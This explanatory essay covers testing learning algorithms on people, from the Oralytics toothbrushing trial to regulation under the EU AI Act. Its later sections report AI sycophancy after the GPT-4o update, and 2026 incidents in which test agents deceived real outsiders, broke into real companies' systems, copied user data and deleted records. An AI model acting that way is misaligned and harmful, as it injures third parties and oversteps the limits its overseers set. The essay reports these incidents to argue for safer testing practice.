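where Q is this score and C is a cost for sending a message. The cost was 80 seconds if the person had brushed well over the past week (more than 111 seconds on average) and had received a message at more than about half of recent decision points. It rose by 40 seconds for anyone who had received one at more than about 80%. This cost stands in for the delayed effect of annoying people, which a bandit otherwise ignores.

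Before each choice, the algorithm used four facts: the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many messages they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. A linear model estimated x, the amount by which a message would raise the reward in that situation. Because x is uncertain, the model produced a range of plausible values. The probability of sending a message was the average, over that range, of

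ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + c·e^(−bx))

Here b sets how steeply the curve rises and c shifts it sideways. With no uncertainty in its estimate, the algorithm would send a message about a third of the time if the estimated effect were zero and nearly 80% of the time if the estimated benefit were ten seconds.

The program used one model for all participants and refitted it every week using everyone's data. This sped up learning, but *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) points out that it also makes each person's messages depend on how everyone else responded, which rules out most standard analyses. A repeat of the trial is more likely to give similar probabilities with the smooth curve than with the more usual sudden jump at x = 0.

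### A simulator built from people who received no messages

The simulator's data came from ROBAS 3, an earlier study that recorded 31 people's brushing for 90 days. For each person, Trella and colleagues fitted a model of whether they would brush at a given time and, if so, for how long. But nobody in ROBAS 3 had received any messages, so the team had to make up the effect of a message.

To set how strongly messages affected simulated brushing, the team started from the average effect of ordinary factors, such as the time of day, in ROBAS 3. They divided that average by eight in half of their simulated environments and by four in the rest, then drew each simulated person's response at random around the result. Experts in dentistry and behaviour expected messages to work better in the evening and at weekends, and less well late in the study or after a day of good brushing, so the team built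 in that pattern. The code also prevented messages from reducing brushing. The team compared the resulting effects with the experts' expectations and found them reasonable, but this agreement doesn't show that the effects or the expectations were accurate for real patients.

The simulator also modeled fatigue. If a person received too many messages, later ones lost some or all of their effect for at least a week. The thresholds for "too many" were the same ones that triggered the penalty in the reward. The simulation could therefore help the team set the size of the penalty, but it couldn't show whether real people tire at those thresholds.

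Two sizes of effect, three levels of fatigue, and brushing habits that either stayed stable or drifted over the study made 12 environments. In each, the team ran eight candidate algorithms through 100 simulated trials of 70 people. The candidates differed in three ways:

- Sharing one model among all participants beat giving each person their own in all 12 environments. With the settings the team eventually chose, the advantage was only 0.4 to 1.2 seconds of brushing per session.
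- Daily updates were hardly better than weekly ones, so the team chose weekly updates, which simplified the later analysis.
- A steeper curve did slightly better, but they chose a flatter one because it would make comparisons after the trial more precise.

A ranking that holds in all 12 environments doesn't depend on any one guess about fatigue or effect size, but it still depends on the guesses all 12 share, including the assumption that messages never do harm.

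A pilot with nine people gave a small sign that this assumption might be wrong. With the other factors at their baseline values, a message seemed to shorten brushing by 57 seconds on average if the person had not opened the app the day before. Having opened it seemed to add 53 seconds to the effect, nearly cancelling the loss. The team called the negative effect "nonsensical" and set the algorithm's starting estimate of it to zero, but kept the 53 seconds. The algorithm therefore began the trial with an estimate that messages greatly helped people who had opened the app the day before. Nine people provide very little evidence for either number, so dropping both would have been more cautious. The algorithm could still correct the estimate as it learnt, and for toothbrushing the mistake would do little harm.

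### Why the design could not change

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* calls decisions about the algorithm's design a "one-way door", meaning that they are hard to reverse. According to *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), the team registered the trial publicly in November 2022, ten months before it began. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires registration so that others can see exactly what researchers tested and try to repeat it. If engineers had kept adjusting the algorithm during the trial, nobody could have said which version produced the results.

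The policy changed every week, but the procedure for changing it stayed fixed, including the reward, the four facts, the update schedule and the limits on the probabilities. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) gives another reason to keep these fixed: small changes to a system that learns from its own actions can cascade into large shifts in the data and in people's engagement. The drawback is that a team may discover a flaw in the second month and have to leave it in place until the end. Researchers can always stop a trial to protect participants, but they need to have planned for any smaller repair.

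### Bounds, fallbacks and alarms

In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) say that an algorithm in a trial must not harm participants and must leave data that scientists can use afterwards. They call this algorithm fidelity.

The bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 on the probability of a message mainly serve the second requirement. They provide data on both actions for a later off-policy evaluation and keep the weight on any single decision from exceeding 1/0.2, or 5. But someone who gains nothing from messages will still receive about 28 of them over 140 decision points.

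The team also planned for component failures. Each morning the program drew up a schedule of messages for the next 70 days, and the phone saved it when the person opened the app. The schedule used current data for the first day and the latest available data for the next two weeks. After that, each message had a 50% chance of being sent. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the old one. If the program could not build a schedule, every message had a 50% chance of being sent. If brushing data arrived damaged, the program stored it but did not learn from it.

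Alarms had three levels. Red meant a threat to participants or to the scientific value of the data, such as a person receiving no messages for a week or one at every opportunity. Yellow meant the algorithm could not learn or choose normally, and green meant someone had to document a problem for the later analysis. Staff also checked message counts on a dashboard every day.

Even a program that works perfectly should occasionally set off a red alarm for a participant who receives no messages in a week. Participants received a message at about 34% of decision points, so the chance of receiving none at all 14 decision points in a week is 0.66¹⁴, or about 0.3%. That implies about two such weeks among the trial's nearly 800 participant-weeks, but the team recorded none. This may be luck, but an alarm that never goes off could also be broken, so it is worth triggering one deliberately before a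 trial starts.

### What went wrong

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the faults that affected the algorithm. The first row comes from the monitoring papers.

| When | Fault | People affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the trial | The central program did not wait long enough for all the schedules | Most of those then enrolled | Phones received blank schedules until staff noticed |
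| 16–17 November 2023 | The algorithm's service crashed | 23 each day | Phones used saved schedules |
| 24–25 January 2024 | The service crashed again | 24 each day | Phones used saved schedules |
| Three days between October and February | The algorithm could not read its database | 7 in total | Each message had a 50% chance of going out |
| Eight days in November and December 2023 | Data on app use was missing or unreadable | 1 each day | The algorithm did not learn from the damaged data |

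The fallbacks worked as planned for the faults in the last four rows. The first fault had no fallback, and staff found it because the dashboard showed that few people had messages scheduled. The central program's engineers fixed it the next business day.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, May 2026) compared this record with that of a second trial, MiWaves, which tested an app meant to reduce cannabis use. The trial included 122 people aged 18 to 25, each for 30 days, and its algorithm updated daily. The paper reports 15 yellow problems and no red ones in Oralytics, and three red problems and one yellow in MiWaves. It does not report whether either app changed anyone's behaviour.

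The red problems in MiWaves came from a cloud computer that ran short of memory, which crashed the algorithm and could have kept messages from going out. The yellow problem is a more worrying precedent. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm, which then gave one participant the decision meant for another. The engineers fixed this within a day. The error hardly mattered with messages about cannabis, but in an insulin trial the same fault would give one patient another patient's dose.

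The Oralytics team had less than two months to build its monitoring and used broad checks, such as a single alert for any failed communication. Engineers then had to find the cause of each alert by hand. The MiWaves team spent longer on much more specific checks, which made faults quicker to diagnose.

Oralytics recorded no red problems, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The team counted the blank schedules as green because the algorithm itself had worked, although it makes no difference to a participant which component failed. An engineering fault also spoiled seven people's data. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) left out ten people, possibly including some of those seven, because synchronisation problems had caused messages to arrive outside their 70 days in the trial. The *npj Digital Medicine* paper gives failing to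 recognise that someone has left a trial as an example of what can cause a red problem, yet the count includes nothing like it.

The saved schedules may have contributed to those stray messages. Each one covered 70 days from the morning the program created it, so a phone that lost contact could have kept delivering messages after the trial ended, though Gullapalli and colleagues don't give this as the cause. An order to stop would not have reached a phone until its owner opened the app. Software is easy to switch off everywhere at once only if its designers make sure the order reaches every device. A saved insulin schedule would need to expire within hours.

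### What the simulation got right and what it missed

After the trial, Trella, Zhang and colleagues built a new simulator from the data of the 72 participants with usable records, this time including real responses to messages. Across 500 simulated trials, one shared model again did better than individual models, averaging 69.7 seconds of brushing compared with 69.4. By this measure, the earlier simulator had ranked the two options correctly but somewhat exaggerated the difference. No real group used individual models, so this result shows only that the two simulations agree, though the second was built from much better data.

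The first simulator divided the day into a morning and an evening window and assumed that every message came before brushing. In the trial, people stated their usual brushing times at the start, and the app used those times throughout. Gullapalli and colleagues found 1,808 windows that contained both a message and a brushing session. In 47.6% of them, the person had already brushed when the message arrived, so it could not have improved the session it was meant for. In the rest, brushing followed the message by 2.2 hours on average. None of the 12 environments included this problem, and the algorithm could not correct it because it could choose only whether to send a message.

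People brushed in 54% of the windows with a message and, by subtraction, in 57% of those without one. The reward discouraged messages to people who were already brushing well, so a larger share probably went to people who brushed less. The difference therefore does not show that the messages backfired. Separating the two explanations requires the probability of sending a message at each decision, so the team saved all of these probabilities.

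To check whether the algorithm had learnt anything, Trella, Zhang and colleagues looked at its estimates in 16 situations over the course of the trial. For each situation, they also simulated 500 trials in which messages had no effect there, to see how often an apparent effect arose by chance. The algorithm seems to have learnt that messages helped people in the evening if they had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It also seems to have learnt that messages did not help people in the morning if they were brushing nearly well enough, had received more messages and had opened the app. This second finding went against the starting assumption taken from the pilot. In another situation the estimate rose steadily, but the simulated trials without any effect produced much the same pattern, so the rise may not reflect learning.

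One or two of the 16 situations could stand out by luck, and the team judged them mostly by comparing plots. Even if the algorithm learned something true about messages, people may not have brushed better overall. The team planned a separate main analysis of whether messages improved brushing but does not seem to have published it yet. Everyone in the trial had the learning algorithm, so the trial can't directly show whether learning was better than a fixed schedule.

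A larger trial, now under way, is due to enrol 230 people and end in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's copy of its registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. MedPath's copy describes a 19-week comparison between the app plus ordinary instruction and ordinary instruction alone. This will test the app as a whole, again without isolating the effect of the learning. The new version also learns when each person tends to brush and schedules its messages accordingly. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) had already tested a simpler form of this idea on the brushing times of 68 people from the first trial. Gazi, Gao and colleagues recommend this general approach of refitting the simulator after each deployment and using it to design the next one.

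### What to borrow from drug trials

Three of the most useful precautions for a first trial come from drug research: treating participants one at a time, enrolling small groups in turn, and letting an independent board recommend stopping the trial.

Waiting after the first person before starting the second works if harm appears during the wait. In the TGN1412 drug trial, ten minutes between volunteers was too short. For an insulin dose, waiting a day would cover most of the danger. Waiting would make little sense for a toothbrushing app, because users' annoyance builds up over weeks and does little damage.

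Small groups limit how many people a common harm can reach. In a traditional cancer trial, three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next group gets a higher one. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if all three are well. With a true rate of serious reactions p, the chance of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

This is 91% if p is 10% and still 49% if p is 30%. Groups this small would detect an algorithm that harms most patients but would often miss one that harms a few.

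Enrolling people in groups also lets developers of a learning algorithm hold the policy fixed while one group is in the trial, update it afterwards, and test the new version in the simulator and on stored records before the next group starts. The adaptive algorithm becomes a series of locked ones, each of them tested. Oralytics also delayed updates, but for a different reason. It kept its starting policy until the first weekly update after the 15th person had joined, so that the algorithm would not act on the responses of just a few people. In simulations, waiting for the 15th person instead of the fifth changed average brushing by less than 0.2 seconds. If delay makes so little difference, developers of riskier algorithms have good reason to wait longer between updates.

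An independent board, usually called a data and safety monitoring board, has no stake in the outcome and reviews results that the investigators may not be allowed to see. It typically meets every few months, which is far too seldom to oversee a program that makes decisions every hour. A sensible arrangement is for the software to pause automatically when it crosses a limit and for the board to decide whether it may restart.

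Drug trials also fix their stopping rules in advance, but rules based on running totals work poorly for an algorithm that keeps learning. Suppose a trial will stop if more than 10% of patients have low blood sugar. Five of the first 100 patients do. Then an update makes the algorithm worse, and four of the next 20 do. The total is 9 out of 120, or 7.5%, so the trial continues even though the rate since the update is 20%. The rule should therefore also be applied to recent patients separately, although the smaller samples will cause more false alarms.

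### What the schemes for AI add

Several groups have proposed testing AI in phases modelled on those of drug trials. In 2025, for example, Jacqueline You and colleagues suggested that hospitals test AI for safety, then efficacy, then effectiveness compared with existing care, and then monitor it in use. These schemes add the silent trial, which has no equivalent in drug research because researchers can't give a patient a drug without it affecting the patient. They also focus more on the people who use the product. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI advice, researchers should describe how users interacted with the system as well as how accurate it was.

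Many developers also increase autonomy in steps. A program may first advise a doctor, then act unless a doctor objects, and finally act alone. If doctors reject a learning algorithm's riskiest doses, it gets no data on their effects and can't learn that they are dangerous. If the records don't show who chose each dose, it may attribute the doctors' good results to its own policy. Permission to act and permission to learn should therefore be separate decisions. A program might act alone with a locked policy before anyone lets it update without approval.

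A scheme for adaptive algorithms would also have to state which parts are fixed in each phase and who may change the rest.

### Limits for a reminder and for a drug dose

The bounds in Oralytics would be dangerous if someone copied them to insulin. A minimum probability of 0.2 for each action is harmless when the actions are a message and no message. Applied to two insulin doses, it would give a patient the wrong one at least 20% of the time even after the algorithm knew which it was. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues note that where an action can have harmful side effects, as a drug can, the patient's current state must restrict which actions are available. For insulin, this means removing unsafe doses first and choosing at random only among those that doctors would accept:

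dose given = the smaller of the learner's dose and the maximum allowed in the patient's current state

A separate program should apply this maximum so that no update can change it. The maximum should fall to zero when glucose is low or the sensor has stopped working.

| Safeguard | Toothbrushing reminder | Insulin dose |
|---|---|---|
| First users | Staff, then a small pilot | One patient, then a wait longer than the insulin acts |
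| Updates | Automatic, by a fixed procedure | Between groups, after tests of the new version |
| Limit outside the learner | A maximum number of messages a day | A maximum dose that depends on current glucose |
| If a component fails | A saved schedule or a coin toss | The patient's usual treatment, and an alert to staff |
| Reason to pause | Far too many messages, or many people leaving | One severe low, or a rise in mild ones |
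| Oversight | A named researcher who checks daily | Doctors at the bedside and an independent board |

A reminder does not always belong in the middle column. In the windows Gullapalli and colleagues examined, nearly half of the Oralytics messages arrived after the person had already brushed, and at worst someone brushed twice. If the messages had been reminders to take a blood-pressure tablet, some people might have taken a second one.

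## Tests that reach people without ethics review

The toothbrushing trial was federally funded research, so an ethics board had to approve it. But most people first encounter a new algorithm outside a trial, when they use a product that its maker has just changed.

In the US, a company that tests its own chatbot or news feed with its own money generally falls under neither the Common Rule for research on human subjects nor the FDA's rules on medical devices. A company comparing two versions of an app can also say that it is improving a product, not seeking generalizable knowledge. Some states have broader rules, such as Maryland, which requires all research on human subjects there to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it.

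A Facebook experiment made this gap well known. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' cheerful posts and others fewer of the gloomy ones, to see whether the users' own posts would change. They changed very slightly. The experiment involved nearly 700,000 people, and nobody had asked for their consent. Two of the three authors had ties to Cornell University, but its ethics board decided that its rules didn't cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After the results appeared in 2014, the journal's editors noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Facebook later admitted that it had handled the study wrongly, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

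### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. It ran offline evaluations, which were benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests, which mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

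The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the new version based on the favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

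OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's A/B test involved real people, but it was poorly suited to finding this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the reward did. A model that has learnt to please users will probably do well on a test of whether users are pleased. Developers make a similar mistake when they check a policy on fresh runs of the simulator that trained it.

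ChatGPT also resembled an adaptive algorithm in that users' ratings of one version helped train the next. OpenAI tested the new version before releasing it, as developers of a riskier algorithm should do between updates, but the tests didn't measure the harm that occurred.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few drug companies could withdraw a product so quickly, but by then the update had been available to everyone for more than two days. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

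The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Both changes seem sensible, though the company still decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

### The Zurich persuasion study

From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a delta symbol to replies that change their mind.

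The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that they wanted a real forum because earlier studies of AI persuasion took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew that researchers were watching. This objection is fair, and much the same one applies to testing a medical chatbot on people pretending to be ill.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,061 posts to three versions of the AI. One received only the post. Another also received a separate model's guesses about the post's author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. The third was trained on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 to analyse.

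| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI with guesses about the author | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI's advantage is large, but the comparison with ordinary users was not randomised, and the exclusions removed more than half of the posts. The profiling, which was the most intrusive part of the study, raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

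Researchers used AI-run accounts to post 1,783 comments on Reddit, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers read each comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful. Their instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

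Unlike OpenAI's update, this study went before an ethics committee, at the University of Zurich. The draft states that the committee approved it, but according to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The researchers told nobody on the forum about the study until the end and broke the forum's rule against AI-written comments. A US board could have blocked a federally funded study like this one by refusing to approve it.

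It is also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. But a university official confirmed to Retraction Watch that the university had issued the lead researcher a formal warning.

The forum's moderators made the study public on 26 April 2025. The researchers argued that the question was important and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The university initially called the risks minimal and the findings important, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that deceiving people in an online community without their consent is not low-risk, and that the users' reactions showed harm. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.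 The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish, and the committee promised to review studies more strictly and consult online communities before future experiments.

People who know that a particular comment comes from an AI will read it differently, so the argument that disclosure would have ruined the study is partly right. But Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists who study misinformation and are cited by Swissinfo, suggest a compromise in which researchers hide a study's exact purpose but still tell people that they are taking part in research and ask to use their data. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators, who had worked with other researchers, to help recruit members willing to see AI-written comments at unannounced times. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than other users, making the results somewhat less realistic, but that seems acceptable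 to avoid deceiving several hundred people.

Stored data was another option. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum without posting anything there. A test like this cannot show whether the original posters would have changed their minds, but it could have shown whether the profiling was likely to be worth trying.

### Simulated settings with real outsiders

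The Zurich researchers meant to affect people. In several tests during 2026, the testers did not, but their AI agents did so anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. In July 2026 it found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, including attempts to deceive people. The institute ended the runs within an hour of raising the alarm and has found no resulting harm, partly because a person outside the test recognised the danger and refused to cooperate. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not expected them to use it to target outsiders.

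The AI company Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In one incident, a model copied a real company's user data and deleted records. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It found the fourth later, while preparing transcripts for an outside investigation.

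A test is harmless to outsiders only if the program has no way to affect them. Engineers have to check this on the system itself, because the test's design and instructions may wrongly describe the setting as simulated. An ethics board would probably not have helped, because these tests were described as involving no human subjects.

### Europe's rules for tests in the real world

The European Union's AI Act has rules for tests outside the laboratory, whoever funds them. These rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI in some regulated products and AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants.

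Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a developer must submit a plan to a national authority before testing such a system in real conditions ahead of its market release. The plan describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.

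Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for the immediate deletion of their personal data. Tests for law enforcement may go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must then have no negative effect on the people involved. Qualified staff must oversee every test. The developer must report any serious incident and reduce the danger immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The authority can carry out unannounced inspections.

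The developer must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This condition suits a hiring program, since an employer can reconsider an applicant. Because injected insulin can't be taken back, a strict reading would limit an insulin-dosing program to advice that a doctor can decline, which is probably right for a first trial anyway.

The EU AI Act's *Article 61* lists what participants must be told before they consent, including the test's purpose, its possible inconvenience, how long they will take part, their right to leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The list does not include whether the system will keep learning during the test. A careful developer would disclose this when describing the nature of the test, but another could follow the list and omit it. The two articles also set no minimum for evidence from simulations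 or stored data before the test, so the national authority has to judge from the plan whether there is enough, much as a US ethics board does.

The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act added a separate rule, *Article 60a*, for products such as vehicles and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. Member states may allow real-world tests of AI in these products if they first adopt a national framework and notify the European Commission. Most of Article 60's conditions carry over, but not the requirement that the AI's decisions be reversible. This omission makes sense because a car cannot undo a turn. The consent rule does carry over, but it protects only people who take part in the test, so it would not have applied to Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed.

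### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but it still covers testing in real-world conditions. Both provisions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

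Articles 60 and 61 would therefore have changed little in the cases above, even if they had applied at the time and in those countries.

| Case | Would Articles 60 and 61 cover it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No. ChatGPT was already on the market, and a general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system. |
| Zurich study | Probably not. The researchers built their system only for research, and arguing on a forum is not an obvious high-risk use. |
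| AISI and Anthropic tests | Probably not. The agents were not high-risk systems undergoing a planned test on people, and nobody could have asked unknown outsiders for consent. |

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether other parts of the Act apply to the last row. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An agent that reaches the internet through a faulty set-up hardly fits that description, so a company could argue that the exclusion for development work still applies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, told MLex (2026) that nobody should read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the exclusion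 better, but the definition gives companies a real argument.

In early December 2026, the European Commission was assessing replies from Anthropic and from OpenAI, whose agents had also broken into another company's systems during a test. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

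Article 61's start date was 2 August 2026, as was Article 60's under the original Act. But the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 60a will have no practical effect in a country until that country adopts a framework.

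Until December 2027, a company apparently needs an authority's approval and applicants' consent to test a new hiring program, but could put the same program on the market without meeting the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, would still apply.

### Is an experiment worse than an untested launch?

Defenders of company experiments point out that companies change their products all the time, and that an untested change also exposes people to risk, usually everyone at once. The bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to judge an experiment more harshly than giving everyone one of the untested versions.

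In a 2019 paper, Meyer and colleagues asked people about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety steps when inserting a tube into a vein. The director could print the steps on doctors' badges or display them on posters. People mostly accepted either measure, but they were more likely to object if the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives.

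A test can prevent far more harm than it causes. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users make a rash decision after using it, and that an update raises this to 1.5%. If a company tests each version on 10,000 users, it should see about 100 rash decisions with the old version and 150 with the new. The difference is about three times its standard error, so the company would probably notice it. The test would harm about 50 additional people, while giving the update to 500 million users without testing it would harm about 2.5 million.

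This is a strong argument for testing, but it works only if the company measures the harm. If the company in the example counted only thumbs-up ratings, it could test the update on a million users, miss the harm, and release it. OpenAI ran an A/B test and still released its update to everyone. Companies have commercial reasons to measure how much people like or use a product, and fewer reasons to look for harms that appear after someone closes the app.

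Meyer's argument also assumes that the company could reasonably have given each version to everyone. The GPT-4o test meets this condition, since OpenAI was deciding whether to release the update. The Zurich study does not, because without it the forum's users would not have received these comments from invented people. Facebook's experiment is harder to classify, because the company already filtered users' feeds but was probably not considering hiding cheerful posts from everyone.

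The argument also doesn't show that a company should test people without their knowledge. A company can ask for volunteers, as in OpenAI's plan. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the company might still need a wider test afterwards, but it would first have a chance to find the worst faults in tests on people who had agreed to the risk.

Requiring a full ethics review for every A/B test would be excessive. Large companies run thousands of them a year, many on details such as the colour of a button. Strict rules for experiments alone could also lead companies to release changes untested, or to stop publishing what they find. A better rule would depend on what the change could do to people, regardless of whether the company calls it a test or a launch. A new button would need no review, but a change to how a chatbot responds to someone in distress would need a reviewer outside the product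 team who could stop it, and a measure of harm chosen before anyone sees the results.
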